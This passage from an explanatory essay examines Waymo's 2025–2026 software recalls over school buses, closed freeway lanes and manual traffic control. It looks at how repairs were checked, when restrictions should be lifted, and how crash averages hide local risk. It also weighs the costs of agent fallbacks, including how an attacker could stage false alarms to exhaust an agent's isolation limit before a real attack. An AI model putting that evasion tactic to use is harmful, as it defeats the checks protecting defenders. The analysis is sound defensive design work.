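### Checking whether a repair worked

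The December 2025 recall concerned school buses. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it had to file with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A long-standing feature kept the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on because its software calculated that it was in the bus's way.

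Waymo found the fault by watching outcomes. A monitor of the car's inputs would have had nothing to detect, because the buses had not changed, and millions of clean miles with the older software had not prevented the fault. The first known event came on 22 September. Engineers investigated a rise in such events in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The cars received 12 citations in the eight weeks from the first event to the end of the repair. NHTSA had opened its own inquiry on 17 October after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

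The incidents continued, and CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district counted another on 1 December. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the repair was complete.

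Most of the school bus incidents that NHTSA counted came after Waymo's software repair, so the repair did not end the problem at once. It may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty software had been in wide use for only about nine weeks when Waymo finished the repair, and the period afterwards is much longer. If there had been 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 27, most would have come after the repair even though the weekly rate had halved. To compare the two periods, NHTSA would need the number of stopped school buses that the cars met in each. The later incidents may also have a different cause, which the inquiry is meant to establish. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

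Three more recalls followed in 2026 over construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic.

| Recall | Filed | Vehicles | State of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Finished 17 November 2025, now under inquiry |
| Freeway construction zones | 2 July 2026 | 3,871 | Finished 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | In development |
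| Manual traffic control | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Finished 6 November 2026 |

The counts for the school-bus and construction-zone recalls come from the filings. For the November recalls, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives a count of 4,488, drawing on the recall documents. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gave 3,871. The July filing has the same number, so the reporter probably took it from the wrong recall.

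The freeway problems began in April, when six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had failed to recognize the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The school-bus fault also came from giving one aim too much priority over another, so a test that checks only whether the car recognizes a bus or a cone could miss both faults.

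Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. In a separate recall over flooded roads, it also tightened its limits on driving in bad weather while it worked on a remedy, according to NHTSA. Keeping an agent out of conditions it handles badly is a good fallback because it takes effect quickly and doesn't need a remote worker for every car. The school-bus filing mentions no such restriction during the eight weeks before the repair was complete.

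Knowing when to lift the restriction is the hard part. Waymo began to install new software on 16 June and to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Rivers reports eight incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. By the rule of three, the new software would have to handle about 300 lane closures in a row without a failure for a company to be 95% confident that its cars fail at fewer than 1% of them. An owner should set a condition like this before the restriction begins, when there is less pressure to end it.

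The recall over manual traffic control followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car had obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then briefly obstructed the officer.

### A good record and a real fault

In Waymo's own comparison from September 2026, its cars had 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. At the time of the school-bus recall, the company had claimed a twelfth as many injury crashes with pedestrians, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*. The insurance institute's study of 2021 to 2024 found a crash rate 68% lower, but it did not measure the same thing. There is little doubt that the cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers, at least in the cities and conditions where they have driven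 most.

The recalls are consistent with that record. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or from the closed lanes, so neither appears in the crash figures. Even if such a fault did cause crashes, it might barely change the average. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs beside a closed lane, and that the cars are 100 times as dangerous there as elsewhere. Their overall crash rate would be about 1% higher, and their advantage over human drivers would still round to 95%. The average would be a reasonable guide for someone choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi, but it would greatly understate the risk to a road worker in the closed lane.

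A crash comparison is also slow because it detects a fault only after someone is hit. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and federal investigators are still examining why. It is useful to monitor how often cars enter closed lanes or pass stopped school buses, because these errors are far more common than injuries and give warning of them.

### What it costs to fall back

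Stopping is the obvious fallback in all three domains, but it has drawbacks, and an adversary may want the agent to stop.

| | Trading | Network defence | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Stop placing orders | Isolate the computer | Stop the car |
| Cost | The shares it already holds can keep falling | Staff can't work, and a hospital may lose a system it needs | The car can block traffic and ambulances |
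| How an adversary could trigger it | Plant alarming news | Fake suspicious activity on an important server | Put traffic cones around the car |
| A milder version | Sell part of the holdings | Cut only the outside connections | Slow down, or pull over out of the traffic |

A trading agent that halts still carries the risk of the positions it holds. If it holds $1 million in shares with a daily standard deviation of 2%, the standard deviation of its gain or loss over a five-day halt is about $45,000. Selling everything removes that risk, but the price may be terrible in a crash, and in August 2007 funds that cut their risk at the same time deepened one another's losses. Simple fallback rules can also lose money. The account that Jia and colleagues ran on its fallback rules fell 26.8% from its peak.

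People disagree about what counts as a safe stop for a car. The industry's standard on levels of automation uses "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue. Smith has argued for years that the term needs a minimum requirement. If a car pauses in moving traffic to wait for remote help, in a way that a human driver would not, Smith would arguably no longer class it as able to drive without a human ready to take over.

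The decision to fall back, like the choice of an alarm threshold, depends on costs. If continuing could cause $100,000 of harm and falling back costs $5,000 whether or not the harm would have occurred, the agent should fall back when the probability of harm is above 5%. A milder fallback that prevents the same harm for $1,000 is worth using above 1%, so an agent with several fallbacks can respond early at little cost.

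An adversary upsets this calculation by deliberately raising the apparent probability of harm. An intruder who can fake a suspicious login for free, and so make the defender isolate a server, can cost the defender $5,000 each time without breaking into it. Milder fallbacks help here too, because they make each false alarm less harmful. A limit on how many computers the agent may isolate in an hour without a person's approval also helps. But an intruder who knows that the limit is ten can set off ten false alarms and then attack an eleventh computer. Similarly, an attacker can fill a malware quarantine with odd but harmless apps before sending the real malware. Once the limit is reached, a person has to decide, so the owner needs enough staff to handle alarms that an attacker has timed to arrive together.
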